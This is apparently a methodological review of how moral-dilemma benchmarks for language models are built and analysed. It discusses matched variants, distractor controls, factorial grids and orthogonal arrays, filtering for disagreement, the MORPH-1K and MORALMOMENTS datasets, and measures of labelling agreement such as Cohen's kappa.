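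But reweighting cannot make up for a combination of features that no dilemma in the set has. The set cannot show whether a vivid description makes models more willing to cheat, and its evidence on relationships and promises comes from three dilemmas.

The effect of relationship also varies between rules, and is nearly four times as large in dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure as in dilemmas about killing. Loyalty may matter more in the pleasure dilemmas because the stakes are lower, but the two groups differ in many other ways. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to vary both stakes and relationship within the same story.

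### Whether what moves people also moves models

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw one version of each scenario. These 20 scenarios covered four rules, so the fairest comparison is with the models' results for the same four.

| Change | People | Average of 22 models, same four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points | 9.5 points |
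| Emotional | 10.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Relational | 12.2 points | 5.8 points |

All three changes moved people and models in the same direction. Changing the relationship had the largest effect of the three on people but the smallest on models, which responded to it about half as much as people did. Models responded to consequences about as much as people did.

The order among people is uncertain because only about 33 people answered each version of each scenario. Chance differences between these groups alone would give the 3.9-point gap between relational and consequentialist shifts a standard error of two to three points. The 6.4-point difference between people and models on relationships is harder to attribute to chance, but the comparison is rough because the models' averages include many scenarios that the people never saw.

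People and a model might both shift by ten points on average, but in different scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also calculated, for each model, the correlation between its shifts and people's shifts across the 20 scenarios. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people in only 35% of the base scenarios, but its shifts correlated fairly well with theirs, at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people in half of the base scenarios, but its correlation for relationship was only 0.09.

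They conclude that a model can match people's judgments without matching their sensitivity to context. This is plausible, but 20 scenarios are too few to rank the models. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero, and only 3 of the 18 they report for the providers' best-aligned models do.

### The whistleblower prompts

Kim and colleagues varied closeness and severity together. In each prompt, someone witnesses a crime, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crime is a fraud, a burglary or an assault, and its severity is minor, moderate, major or critical. For example, the frauds range from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000.

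Each prompt ends by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself reports it. Four levels of severity and four of closeness make 16 combinations. Each combination has 27 prompts per question (three types of crime, three descriptions and three wordings of the relationship), for a total of 16 × 27 × 3 = 1,296 prompts. Because every combination has the same number of prompts, severity and closeness are independent, unlike in the skewed set of 200 dilemmas about close victims and strangers.

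Changing the severity level changes more in some scenarios than in others, though the design presents severity as a single feature. The frauds differ mainly in the amount of money, which grows tenfold at each level. The burglaries also differ in method, from slipping through an open door to cutting through a security gate. A model that recommends reporting the burglar who cut through the gate may be responding to the planning and the damage as well as the loss.

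Six models answered the prompts, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effects had the same direction in all six and for all three questions. Models favoured reporting more often as the crime became worse and less often as the culprit became closer. But the rates depended heavily on the question:

- When asked whether it is right to report, every model had a median rate above 90% across the 16 cells, and closeness made little difference.
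- When asked whether people report, models answered "yes" only about half the time on average, and the rate varied widely with closeness and severity.
- When asked whether they report, models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on average, much as they did when asked what is right.

OpenAI's o3-mini showed the gap when asked about a critical burglary by the witness's best friend. It answered that reporting the friend was right, since personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act, but that people do not report in this situation, because of loyalty.

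*Mind the Gap*, an abstract describing a very similar experiment, reports the same difference between a model's own stance and its predictions about people. One question was whether the model would advise the witness to report. This may be the most relevant question for a chatbot that people consult, but the abstract gives no separate result for it.

These results differ from the human evidence. For the students tested by Tassy and colleagues, closeness affected what they would do more than what they found acceptable. For the models, it had little effect on either. The models still predicted that closeness would affect people strongly, so a language model can apparently describe people's partiality without showing it in its own answers.

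Some of the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a valid answer to the question about its own decision only 82% of the time, and the missing answers might have changed its rate. The predictions agreed closely with the judgments of four human annotators on 80 scenarios, but the annotators were members of the research team. According to the paper, they decided whether each crime *should* be reported, which is closer to the question about what is right than to the one about what people do.

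The gap between rightness and prediction is not universal either. Kim and colleagues also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model. In one version's answers, people report 75% of the time but reporting is right only 58% of the time. In the answers from two others, the model itself would report 53% and 61% of the time, well below the rates at which reporting is right (84% and 77%). Later stages of training may explain some of these differences, but the versions also differ in size.

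### What a set of critical crimes would have hidden

The heatmaps in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* show the reporting rate in each of the 16 cells, with one map per question. Readers could use them to check whether the researchers would still have noticed the effect of closeness if they had used only critical crimes.

A set containing only critical-severity prompts would probably not have shown the effect of closeness on the questions about rightness and the model's own decision. The average rate over all levels of severity is above 90%, and it rises with severity, so the average for critical prompts must be higher still, which leaves little room for closeness to lower it. A critical-only set would also have just 27 prompts at each level of closeness. If the rate fell from 95% for strangers to 90% for relatives, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 14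 points. The researchers could easily have concluded that closeness has no effect on models.

For the question about other people, a set with only critical cases would probably still have shown an effect of closeness on predictions. The average rate for that question is near 50%, so it could move in either direction, and o3-mini predicted silence even about a critical burglary when the burglar was a best friend.

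So whether a level of stakes is too extreme depends on the question as well as the dilemma. Someone who wants to study relationships should include crimes minor enough that the model doesn't strongly favor one answer, such as the $20 expense claim. Any pilot should use the exact question planned for the main test.

### Whether answers rise in order

Comparing a minor crime with a critical one shows only whether the answers differ. If a model is sensitive to stakes, its answers should also move in a consistent direction across the levels of severity in between. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* calls this monotonicity and tests it with scenarios in which a language model acts as an agent, meaning it can take actions as well as write text.

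The three scenarios involve a chemical leak, whether to recommend an upgrade to an elderly customer who earlier declined one because of the cost, and a request about how a financial company uses personal data. Each has five levels of escalation. The test allows a model to keep the same answer or change it once as the stakes rise, but not to switch back and forth. The change can go in either direction because the measured action differs between scenarios. For example, more harm from the leak is a reason to intervene, while a higher price is a reason not to recommend the upgrade.

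Two levels can't test monotonicity, because any two rates are in order. Five rates can fall in 120 orders, only two of which run steadily up or down, so a random order would pass less than 2% of the time. Kim and colleagues' four levels of severity are also enough for a useful test, since a random order would pass about 8% of the time.

The test is fair only if the levels are in order. The price of the upgrade meets this condition well, because paying more is plainly worse for the customer. But the chemical leak begins as a contained breach and ends by poisoning a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, so the kind of victim changes along with the amount of harm. Someone who cares much less about animals than about children may see a sudden jump where the designers intended a gradual rise.

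None of the nine models tested behaved coherently across all three scenarios. A model could have failed even if its answers rose in order, because the researchers' idea of coherence also requires it to give stable answers when only the wording changes, avoid splitting its answers evenly, and reject an option when every party prefers another that the authorities permit.

In the most striking failure, paraphrasing the scenario at a single level of escalation changed how often a model took the measured action by up to 99 percentage points. A researcher who wrote each level in new words could easily mistake such a change for a response to the stakes. The design guards against this by combining every level with the same five paraphrases. If one paraphrase makes a model more willing to act at every level, its effect cancels out when the researcher compares the levels.

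### Whether any added text would do the same

This sensitivity to wording raises a doubt about Contextual MoralChoice. Its consequentialist and emotional variants add about ten words to each description, and perhaps adding any ten words would change a model's response. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested such changes on dilemmas from the same source. They collected 30 short personal stories, of which ten were pleasant (such as a picnic), ten neutral (such as getting ready for work) and ten unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. A typical prompt began with one of the stories, followed by "Later" and the dilemma.

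Four models answered the 680 ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice and 687 others in which one action is clearly better. Unpleasant stories made all four less likely to follow the moral rule, although the change was not significant for GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3-4B in the ambiguous dilemmas. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, whose probability of following the rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average in the clear cases.

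Shaw and colleagues also ran the dilemmas with no added text and with neutral stories. In the clear cases, the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral stories for any model was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's fall came from adding a story at all, and a smaller part from its unpleasantness. Pleasant stories also lowered Llama's rate but tended to raise the other models' rates.

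The same pattern appeared when Shaw and colleagues asked models to judge other people's everyday actions. Unpleasant stories made Qwen3-4B more likely to call an action wrong, by more than 20 percentage points compared with no story and more than 15 compared with a neutral story. GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences on this test.

These results make it harder to interpret the shifts of 5 to 15 points in Contextual MoralChoice, especially for small models. The shift from the emotional variant is the most doubtful, because that variant adds unpleasant content, and such content made models break rules even when it was unrelated to the dilemma. The shift from the relational variant is the least doubtful, because that variant adds only a word or two on average. It was also the smallest shift in models, as one would expect if extra text contributed to the other two shifts.

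But the distractors average 941 characters, far longer than any of the variants and several times the length of a typical MoralChoice description, so ten added words probably have a smaller effect. GPT-4.1, which both groups tested, was also fairly resistant to the distractors. This suggests that the doubt applies less to larger models, though one example is weak evidence.

A better control would add an irrelevant clause of the same length in the same place. In the hostage dilemma, the researcher could add that the gang's leader lives in a large house near the coast, then subtract the effect of this clause from that of the consequentialist one. If the consequentialist clause raised the rate of killing by 9 points and the irrelevant clause raised it by 3, about 6 points would be due to the content.

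Another control would add a reason to keep the rule. All three variants in Contextual MoralChoice add a reason to break it, so they can't distinguish a response to that reason from a tendency to break rules more often whenever the text changes. For example, the gang's leader could be the decision-maker's brother and the hostages could be strangers. A model that favours relatives should then choose to kill less often than in the base version, while a model with the general tendency would choose to kill more often.

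### What pairs can show, and what a varied pool can

Matched pairs estimate the effect of a feature more precisely than a pool of unrelated dilemmas. Suppose the rate of rule-breaking has a standard deviation of 30 points between dilemmas, while the effect of closeness has a standard deviation of 10. With 178 pairs, the average effect has a standard error of 10/√178 = 0.75 points. With 178 dilemmas about relatives and 178 unrelated ones about strangers, the standard error is 30 × √(2/178) = 3.2 points. The pool would need (2 × 30²)/10² = 18 times as many dilemmas to match the precision of the pairs.

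Researchers can also use pairs to look for a feature inside a model. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read both versions of a dilemma, subtracted one recording from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The subtraction cancels out content that the two versions share, which unrelated dilemmas would not have. Adding the average difference back into the model's activity made its answers more sensitive to the variant, and subtracting it made them less so. Scores on three other benchmarks fell by one to three points. Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that the average may still include some effect of the extra length.

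A varied pool is better for finding out how widely an effect holds. Contextual MoralChoice contains 887 texts but only 302 situations, and Kim and colleagues' 1,296 prompts are built from 36 descriptions of crimes. Both sets would score well on a count of relationship levels, but neither shows how closeness affects models in situations it doesn't include. Researchers should therefore publish the number of separate situations alongside the number of texts, and count features for both.

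A pool can also reveal influences that nobody planned to study, as MoCa did with its story about children selected by race. Pairs test only the changes a researcher thought to make and keep the rest of the original dilemma fixed. If every base dilemma involves a reversible loss, adding more relational variants will not show whether closeness matters more when the loss is permanent.

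## Crossing features in a grid: the 750-prompt ethics set and MORPH-1K

A researcher can use a grid to cover situations that existing dilemmas leave out. This involves listing the levels of several features, forming every combination, and having a language model write new stories for each one. *Me, Myself, and π* and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* both use this method, but they differ in how many stories they generate per combination and how they select which to keep.

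### Four lists and 750 prompts

*Me, Myself, and π* tests whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In one task, a model reads a dilemma and predicts, without reasoning, how likely it is to choose each option after reasoning step by step. The researchers compare this prediction with the average of ten reasoned answers. A model could do well by naming the option any model would choose, so the researchers wanted varied dilemmas with no agreed answer. They built their prompts from four lists.

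| List | Levels |
|---|---|
| Moral conflict | Truth or avoiding harm; short term or long term; justice or mercy; individual or community; loyalty or truth; autonomy or paternalism |
| Relationship | Stranger; intimate (spouse, sibling, child); transactional (boss, employee, client); adversarial (such as a rival); vulnerable (child, elderly person, sick patient) |
| Setting | Medical; corporate; civic or legal; domestic; technological |
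| Complication | Uncertain outcome; unequal information; irreversibility; a bad precedent; scarcity |

This makes 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 combinations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each. Each relationship appears in 150 prompts, and each pairing of a relationship with a complication appears in 30, so knowing a prompt's item from one list doesn't help predict its item from another.

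One cell combines loyalty or truth, an intimate relationship, a medical setting and irreversibility, meaning that one option is permanent while the other involves waiting for more information and risking a delay. The pharmacist's case fits with small changes. In an invented version, she finds that her brother, a nurse, has signed for morphine that appears on no patient's chart. Option A is to report him tonight, which would permanently end his nursing career. Option B is to wait for Friday's audit, which will show whether the charts are wrong, but he may be treating patients under the influence until then.

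The prompt specifies the relationship, the kind of conflict and the permanence of one option. None of the lists includes stakes, number affected, personal agency or intention, so these were left to Gemini. The same cell could have produced a low-stakes dilemma about a doctor whose husband has exaggerated his qualifications on a conference badge.

Some levels also overlap. The decision-maker's own sick daughter is both "intimate" and "vulnerable". Most medical dilemmas involve a sick patient, so the prompts for "stranger" and "vulnerable" may produce much the same stories in that setting. Loyalty is hard to combine with a stranger, because the researchers define it as protecting a friend or group. Given such a prompt, Gemini may add a friend and give the stranger a minor part.

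### Irreversible or uncertain, but never both

The five complications are different problems, not levels of one feature, and each prompt includes only one. Reversibility and uncertainty are both complications, so 150 prompts include a choice that nobody can undo, 150 include an option with a 50% chance of failure, and none includes both.

The missing combination, a choice that is both permanent and uncertain, matters because a patient might accept a permanent operation that is certain to work, or an uncertain treatment that doctors can stop, and still refuse a permanent operation that fails half the time. The grid was not built to show whether models make this distinction. Gemini may have written some permanent and uncertain choices without being asked, especially in medical stories, but finding them would require labeling the finished texts.

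Every prompt also contains some complication, so a researcher can compare irreversibility with scarcity, but not with an otherwise similar reversible choice. Replacing the list of complications with two separate lists, "reversible or irreversible" and "certain or 50% failure", would fix both problems. Crossing these with the other three lists would take only 6 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 600 prompts, but would drop the other three complications.

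### A filter for disagreement

After Gemini wrote the 750 dilemmas, Gemini, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast judged them. The researchers asked each judge five times for its probability of choosing each option and averaged the answers. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three judges' probability distributions lie from their average. It equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. They kept a dilemma if the divergence exceeded 0.2.

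| Judges' probabilities of option A | Divergence (bits) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.35 | Yes |
| 80%, 80%, 20% | 0.25 | Yes, if the threshold is in bits |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.08 | No |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0 | No |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | No |

The paper's appendix gives no unit for the threshold. With natural logarithms, the divergence in the second row would be 0.17 and the dilemma would fail.

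The last row matters more, because the divergence is zero when all three judges are undecided, just as it is when they all confidently give the same answer. The filter therefore discards the most evenly balanced dilemmas along with the easiest ones, and keeps those on which models give fairly firm and opposite answers. This suits a test of self-prediction, where one model's answer should be a poor guide to another's, but it would be an odd way to choose dilemmas for testing how models handle hard choices.

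Only 196 of the 750 dilemmas passed, or 26%. At least 554 cells are therefore empty.

### Whether the survivors are balanced

*Me, Myself, and π* does not break down the 196 survivors by level, but some imbalance is almost certain. Even if survival were unrelated to the features, each relationship would keep about 39 of its 150 dilemmas on average, and chance could easily leave one with 30 and another with 49.

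Whether a dilemma passed probably did depend on its features, because models agree more on some subjects than on others. In the whistleblower experiment by Kim and colleagues, nearly all models rated reporting a crime as right, whoever had committed it. If the three judges did the same here, few dilemmas about loyalty or truth would have passed.

A filter can also create confounding that the grid had ruled out. For example, 120 prompts combine a stranger or an intimate with irreversibility or an uncertain outcome, with 30 in each cell. If the judges disagree on 60% of the dilemmas that combine an intimate with irreversibility and on 20% of the others, a filter that keeps only the dilemmas they disagree on leaves 18 in that cell and 6 in each of the other three. The correlation between relationship and complication then rises from zero to 0.25.

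The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Two of the ten models that the paper tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, served as judges. Comparing their values on the 196 dilemmas would probably show large differences, because the researchers selected the dilemmas partly for such differences.

The imbalance would be easy to measure, because the researchers stored the four labels with each dilemma. They could have avoided it by filtering within each cell, asking Gemini for new stories until one passed. At a pass rate of 26%, this would take about 2,870 stories in total. Some cells might never produce a contested dilemma, which would also be useful to know.

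### MORPH-1K: from 4,532 vignettes to 1,000

*A Scalable Approach* does select within cells. Its set, MORPH-1K, uses Moral Foundations Theory, according to which human morality rests on five psychological systems, or foundations. Each has a virtue and a vice: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, and sanctity/degradation. The grid includes each of the ten virtues and vices alone and every pair drawn from two different foundations, 50 combinations in all. Crossing these with four social domains (interpersonal, professional, societal, and relations with outsiders) gives 200 cells.

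Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first derived 52 themes, such as "treachery and broken trust" for betrayal, from a dictionary that scores more than 3,000 words for their association with each foundation. The 52 single themes and the 1,081 pairs of themes from different foundations make 1,133 combinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette per combination in each domain, 4,532 in all.

The researchers checked the results with the same dictionary and rejected 318 vignettes that had too few moral words or scored too low on the intended foundation, leaving 4,214. They then used stratified selection, with a quota of five vignettes per cell. Four cells, mostly involving sanctity, had only three or four vignettes left and contributed all of them, so other cells must have supplied the missing four to eight. The final 1,000 vignettes include between 248 and 252 from each domain.

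Those cells probably ran short because they started with so few candidates. A cell for a single virtue or vice started with only five or six vignettes, one per theme, while a cell for a pair started with at least 25. With an overall rejection rate of 7%, a paired cell was very unlikely to fall below its quota by losing 21 of 25 vignettes, but a single-trait cell could fall short after one rejection. Asking for two vignettes per theme in the single-trait cells would probably have prevented the shortage.

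The same difference affects the quality of the vignettes. When a cell had more than five candidates, the researchers chose those with the highest dictionary scores because they were the clearest examples. They could pick the top five of 25 or more in a paired cell, but had to take nearly everything in a single one. If models later did better on paired vignettes, this difference in selection might be the reason.

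Choosing clear examples also reduces variety within each cell. A story about betrayal that uses none of the usual words for it is unlikely to be selected, although it may better test whether a model notices the betrayal. The dictionary doesn't separate the foundations cleanly either. "Integrity", for instance, is a core word in themes for care, fairness, authority and sanctity.

The grid leaves out most of the eight scenario features. Its social domains relate to relationship and role, but nothing controls stakes, reversibility or intention. The themes for harm include killing and torture, while those for fairness include awards and wages, so stakes may well differ between foundations. The prompt asked for everyday settings, which should narrow the gap. But the first set by Fränken and colleagues had an unplanned difference in severity that only human ratings revealed.

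### Whether models name the same features

An experiment with MORPH-1K tested whether irrelevant text distracts models from what matters morally. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each vignette in its original form and in five noisy versions. Three of the noisy versions began with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, one began with an unrelated chat, and one added irrelevant details to the vignette itself.

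To compare the lists, the researchers used embeddings to match each feature with the most similar one in the other list, then averaged the similarity scores. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. Lists for unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The noise changed the number of features significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, but the researchers conclude that the content remained largely the same. They also tried a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scored about as low as unrelated lists in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

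This is good evidence that noise does not make current models misread a case entirely, but weaker evidence that they list all the same features. If nine of ten features in a list each score 0.87 and noise replaces the tenth with something unrelated that scores 0.60, the average falls only to 0.84, even if the lost feature should have decided the case. Comparing two separate answers to the same clean text would show how much the lists vary without noise.

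The paper's own example also raises a doubt about what counts as irrelevant. Anika Patel wants to end a family ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives and pay an agency instead, but her father objects. The noisy version adds ticking clocks, creaking chairs and the fact that Anika is a nurse. Her father could reasonably say that being a nurse gives her a special duty to help, and role obligations are one of the eight features. A model that lists her profession has therefore arguably identified a relevant feature.

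The researchers present their result as a challenge to more pessimistic findings, including those of Kilov and colleagues, whose lead author is the same. MORPH-1K is much broader than that earlier experiment, which used only 12 vignettes, three from each of four existing collections. But the earlier experiment asked people to compare models' answers with those of other people, while MORPH-1K measures only whether a model's answer stays the same. A model that misses the same consideration every time would do badly in the earlier experiment but well on MORPH-1K. The new result is also compatible with Shaw and colleagues' finding that distracting stories change models' choices, since a model can list the same features and weigh them differently.

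### One story per cell or several

With only one story per cell, readers can't tell whether a model's answer reflects the combination of features or the way Gemini wrote the story. If a model reports the pharmacist's brother, the cause might be the permanence of the penalty, or a detail such as the morphine or the word "tonight".

Paraphrases, like those in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, can rule out the word "tonight" as an explanation. That study also varies what the people involved want (no agreement, all in favour, all against), which turns its 25 versions of each scenario into 75. But paraphrases keep the plot, and the study has only three plots. Researchers need several different stories with the same features to learn whether the morphine matters.

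Averages over many cells are less affected by the peculiarities of single stories, which partly cancel out. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two relationships in the 750-prompt set, assuming that a model's rate of choosing option A has a standard deviation of 30 points between stories.

| Comparison | All 750 dilemmas | 196 survivors, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole set | 3.5 points | 6.8 points |
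| Within one moral conflict | 8.5 points | 16.6 points |
| Between two single cells | 42 points | Usually impossible |

So one story per cell is a reasonable way to estimate the average effect of relationship, but it can't show how a model handles a particular combination.

Several sets are designed to have more than one scenario per combination. The prompt in *Right vs. Right* (2024) requests five diverse scenarios at once for each combination of domain and conflicting values, which lets the model avoid repeating itself. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also plans five samples per configuration. One part crosses 72 tasks with seven ratios of people harmed to people saved, from 1:10 to 10:1. That would make 2,520 samples, but the paper reports 2,105, so some configurations must have fewer than five samples or none.

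Whether five stories per cell are enough depends on the measure. With the standard deviation assumed above, comparing two such cells gives a standard error of 19 points, which is still too large to be of much use. The similarity scores in MORPH-1K vary far less, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the same comparison would have a standard error of only 0.02. The researchers could have reported whether noise does more damage in vignettes about sanctity than in ones about care, but they published averages over the whole set, which leave most of the grid's detail unused.

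### The price of a full grid

A grid grows quickly as features are added. If all eight scenario features had three levels, the grid would have 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. (The total given earlier was 4,374 because intention has only two levels.) Five stories per cell would make 32,805 dilemmas, too many for people to check carefully.

An orthogonal array is a much smaller selection of cells in which every pair of levels from any two features appears equally often. For eight features with three levels each, 27 cells are enough, and each pair of levels appears in three of them. A smaller array for four features shows how this works.

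| Stakes | Number affected | Relationship | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | One | Stranger | Full |
| Minor | A few | Friend | None |
| Minor | Many | Relative | Partial |
| Serious | One | Friend | Partial |
| Serious | A few | Relative | Full |
| Serious | Many | Stranger | None |
| Grave | One | Relative | None |
| Grave | A few | Stranger | Partial |
| Grave | Many | Friend | Full |

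The full grid would have 81 rows. In these nine, every level of stakes appears once with every relationship, and the same is true of any other two columns. Each feature is therefore independent of each of the others, and a researcher who checked only pairs of features would find no problem.

Testing only some of the combinations mixes the effects of single features with interactions between others. Suppose a model ignores relationship and reversibility, and breaks a rule 80% of the time when many people face a grave loss and 20% of the time otherwise. Only the last row has many people facing a grave loss, and its victims are friends. The average for friends is therefore (20 + 20 + 80)/3 = 40%, compared with 20% for strangers and for relatives. The researcher would wrongly report a 20-point bias towards friends and an effect of full reversibility.

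More stories per row would only measure the false effect more precisely. The 27-row array has the same weakness. Eight features with three levels each have 16 separate effects, and their 28 pairs add 112 interaction effects, which is too many to estimate from 27 rows. The array works only if the interactions are negligible. In moral psychology they often are not, as the experiments on personal force and intention showed.

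*Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) provides designs between these extremes. Its arrays separate single effects and all two-feature interactions from one another, provided that interactions among three or more features are negligible. They also allow a mix of two-level and three-level features, which suits a list where intention has only two levels. For eight three-level features, an array of 243 rows can be enough. That is a twenty-seventh of the full grid, and a small team could easily read it. With one story per row, the team could estimate every pairwise interaction and use the remaining variation to judge roughly how much the stories themselves matter.

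Arrays can also include combinations that make no sense. The last row above calls for a grave loss that someone can fully undo, which is impossible if "grave" means death. The researcher could widen "grave" to include losses such as a long prison sentence that a court may still overturn before it begins. Deleting the row would break the balance, and so would a filter like the one for the 750 dilemmas, so the researcher has to replace any story that fails a check with another written for the same row.

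## Features labelled by a language model: the MORALMOMENTS dilemmas

A grid specifies the features that each story should have, but someone has to label the finished text to check. Labelling 1,000 dilemmas on eight features takes 8,000 decisions, or 16,000 if two people label everything. Model-assisted labelling, in which a language model assigns the labels and people check some or all of them, is much cheaper.

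MORALMOMENTS, the set of 135 Reddit dilemmas in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, is a well-documented example of human-written dilemmas labelled by a language model. The study tested whether people change a moral judgment when they learn how many others disagree and how certain those others are. The dilemmas come from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose them from 102,998 posts and favoured those on which readers were closely divided.

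### Two prompts and three runs

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna labelled each post without seeing the forum's verdicts or the participants' answers. In one prompt, the researchers asked it to rate severity from 1 to 7. They described what each odd rating meant and reserved the even ratings for cases in between.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial | Taste, etiquette, mild annoyance |
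| 3 | Moderate | Limited hurt feelings, a spoiled occasion, small sums |
| 5 | Serious | Significant money, a damaged close relationship, lasting distress |
| 7 | Grave | Physical safety, health, a child's welfare, custody, financial ruin, a permanent family break |

The model was not to guess at facts missing from the post.

With a second prompt, the model labelled who was affected, choosing one or more of five groups: the author, family or a partner, friends, regular contacts such as colleagues and neighbours, and strangers. An earlier scheme had allowed only one group, so it could not describe a conflict that affected several. In the same prompt, the model labelled whether anyone affected was vulnerable: a child, another vulnerable person (someone elderly, ill or disabled), or nobody. Neither prompt included an "unstated" option, so "nobody" also covers posts that give no information about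 anyone's age or health.

The model labelled every post three times. The researchers averaged the three severity ratings and took the majority answer for the other labels. The severity ratings were identical for 98 posts and differed by one point for the other 37. The vulnerability labels were unanimous for 126 posts. The model was very consistent, but it could have made the same mistake all three times.

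### Agreement with people

To test the language model's accuracy, three people labelled a random sample of 50 posts for affected parties and vulnerability. Three people also compared 68 pairs of posts and chose the more serious one in each. The researchers treated the majority answer as correct and calculated precision, recall and F1. For a label such as "child", precision is the share of the model's "child" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of posts needing that label that got it. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

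| Label | Model's precision | Model's recall | Model's F1 | Average person's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Anyone vulnerable | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| A child | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| More serious of two posts | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's own vote helped to decide the majority.

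The vulnerability label is the weakest. The model found every post in which the majority of annotators saw a vulnerable person, but the majority saw nobody vulnerable in 44% of the posts it labelled that way. The published figures fit a sample in which the majority labelled 15 posts as vulnerable and the model labelled 27. The annotators also disagreed with each other, since the same arithmetic implies that one labelled 10 posts as vulnerable and another labelled 24.

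The likely cause is the word "affected". In one post, someone asks to jump a queue because they have children waiting, and the author refuses. The model labelled this "child", but a reader could reasonably say that waiting slightly longer for a parent hardly affects the children. A rule for such cases might improve the labels more than a better model would.

The strong result for affected parties pools five labels, one of which applies to almost every post. The post's author is affected in 134 of the 135 posts, which accounts for 134 of the model's 301 selections. If those are all correct and the sample resembles the whole set, precision is about 77% for the other four labels, compared with 87% for all five. The researchers give no separate figure for strangers.

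The severity check tests only the order of the posts. A model that rated every post one point too high would still choose the more serious post in each pair, so the check can't show whether a rating of 5 is correct.

### No grave harm to strangers

According to these labels, the median severity is 4, and half of the dilemmas are rated between 3 and 5. Family or partners are affected in 73% of the dilemmas, strangers in 22%, regular contacts in 15% and friends in 14%. A vulnerable person, usually a child, is affected in 46%.

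No dilemma that affects a stranger has a severity above 5, although the set looks varied when these figures are considered separately. Researchers therefore cannot use it to study how people judge grave harm to strangers. If they compared harm to relatives with harm to strangers, the family dilemmas would include more serious cases, so the comparison would mix the effects of relationship and severity. They could avoid this by using only dilemmas rated 5 or lower, but the result would apply only to such cases.

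Grave harm is rare, even within families. Only five dilemmas have a severity above 6, and four of them affect family. In one, a woman hands her sister's child over to protective services.

The gap has several possible causes. Forum users may mostly ask about people they know. The researchers also left out distressing topics such as death, which probably removed some of the gravest cases. The severity scale may contribute too, because three of its six examples of grave stakes are a child's welfare, custody and a permanent family break. A model that follows these examples is more likely to give a 7 to a family dispute than to a conflict between strangers.

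Researchers who use a forum can only search for more posts, but those who generate dilemmas can ask a language model for the missing combination. The model could write about a doctor whose patient has epilepsy, still drives and has begged her to tell nobody. The people at risk are strangers on the road, and the possible harm is death.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement, the share of dilemmas on which two labellers choose the same label, can be high even if one of them never reads the text. If 95 of 100 dilemmas involve an irreversible loss, a labeller that always answers "irreversible" agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time.

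Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. The correct labels are "irreversible" 95% of the time and the lazy labeller's are "irreversible" 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0.

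In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled which action was preferable in 100 moral dilemmas. Two of them agreed 65% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.30, because chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

When a level is rare, a single mistake can change kappa sharply. Suppose a better labeller gets 94 of the 95 irreversible dilemmas right and three of the five reversible ones. Raw agreement is 97% and kappa is 0.65. With one more mistake on a reversible dilemma, kappa falls to 0.48. Researchers should therefore also report precision and recall for each level, with the number of dilemmas used to calculate each figure.

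Some researchers use a variant called PABAK, which *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports alongside another form of kappa. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one. It avoids sudden drops of this kind, but it would give the lazy labeller a score of 0.90, so it is a poor test of whether a labeller can recognise the rare level.

### Labelling a generated set

The work begins with the annotation scheme, which social scientists call a codebook. It needs examples of borderline cases. For reversibility, one example might be a prison sentence, which is partly reversible because a court can release the prisoner but cannot give back the years already served.

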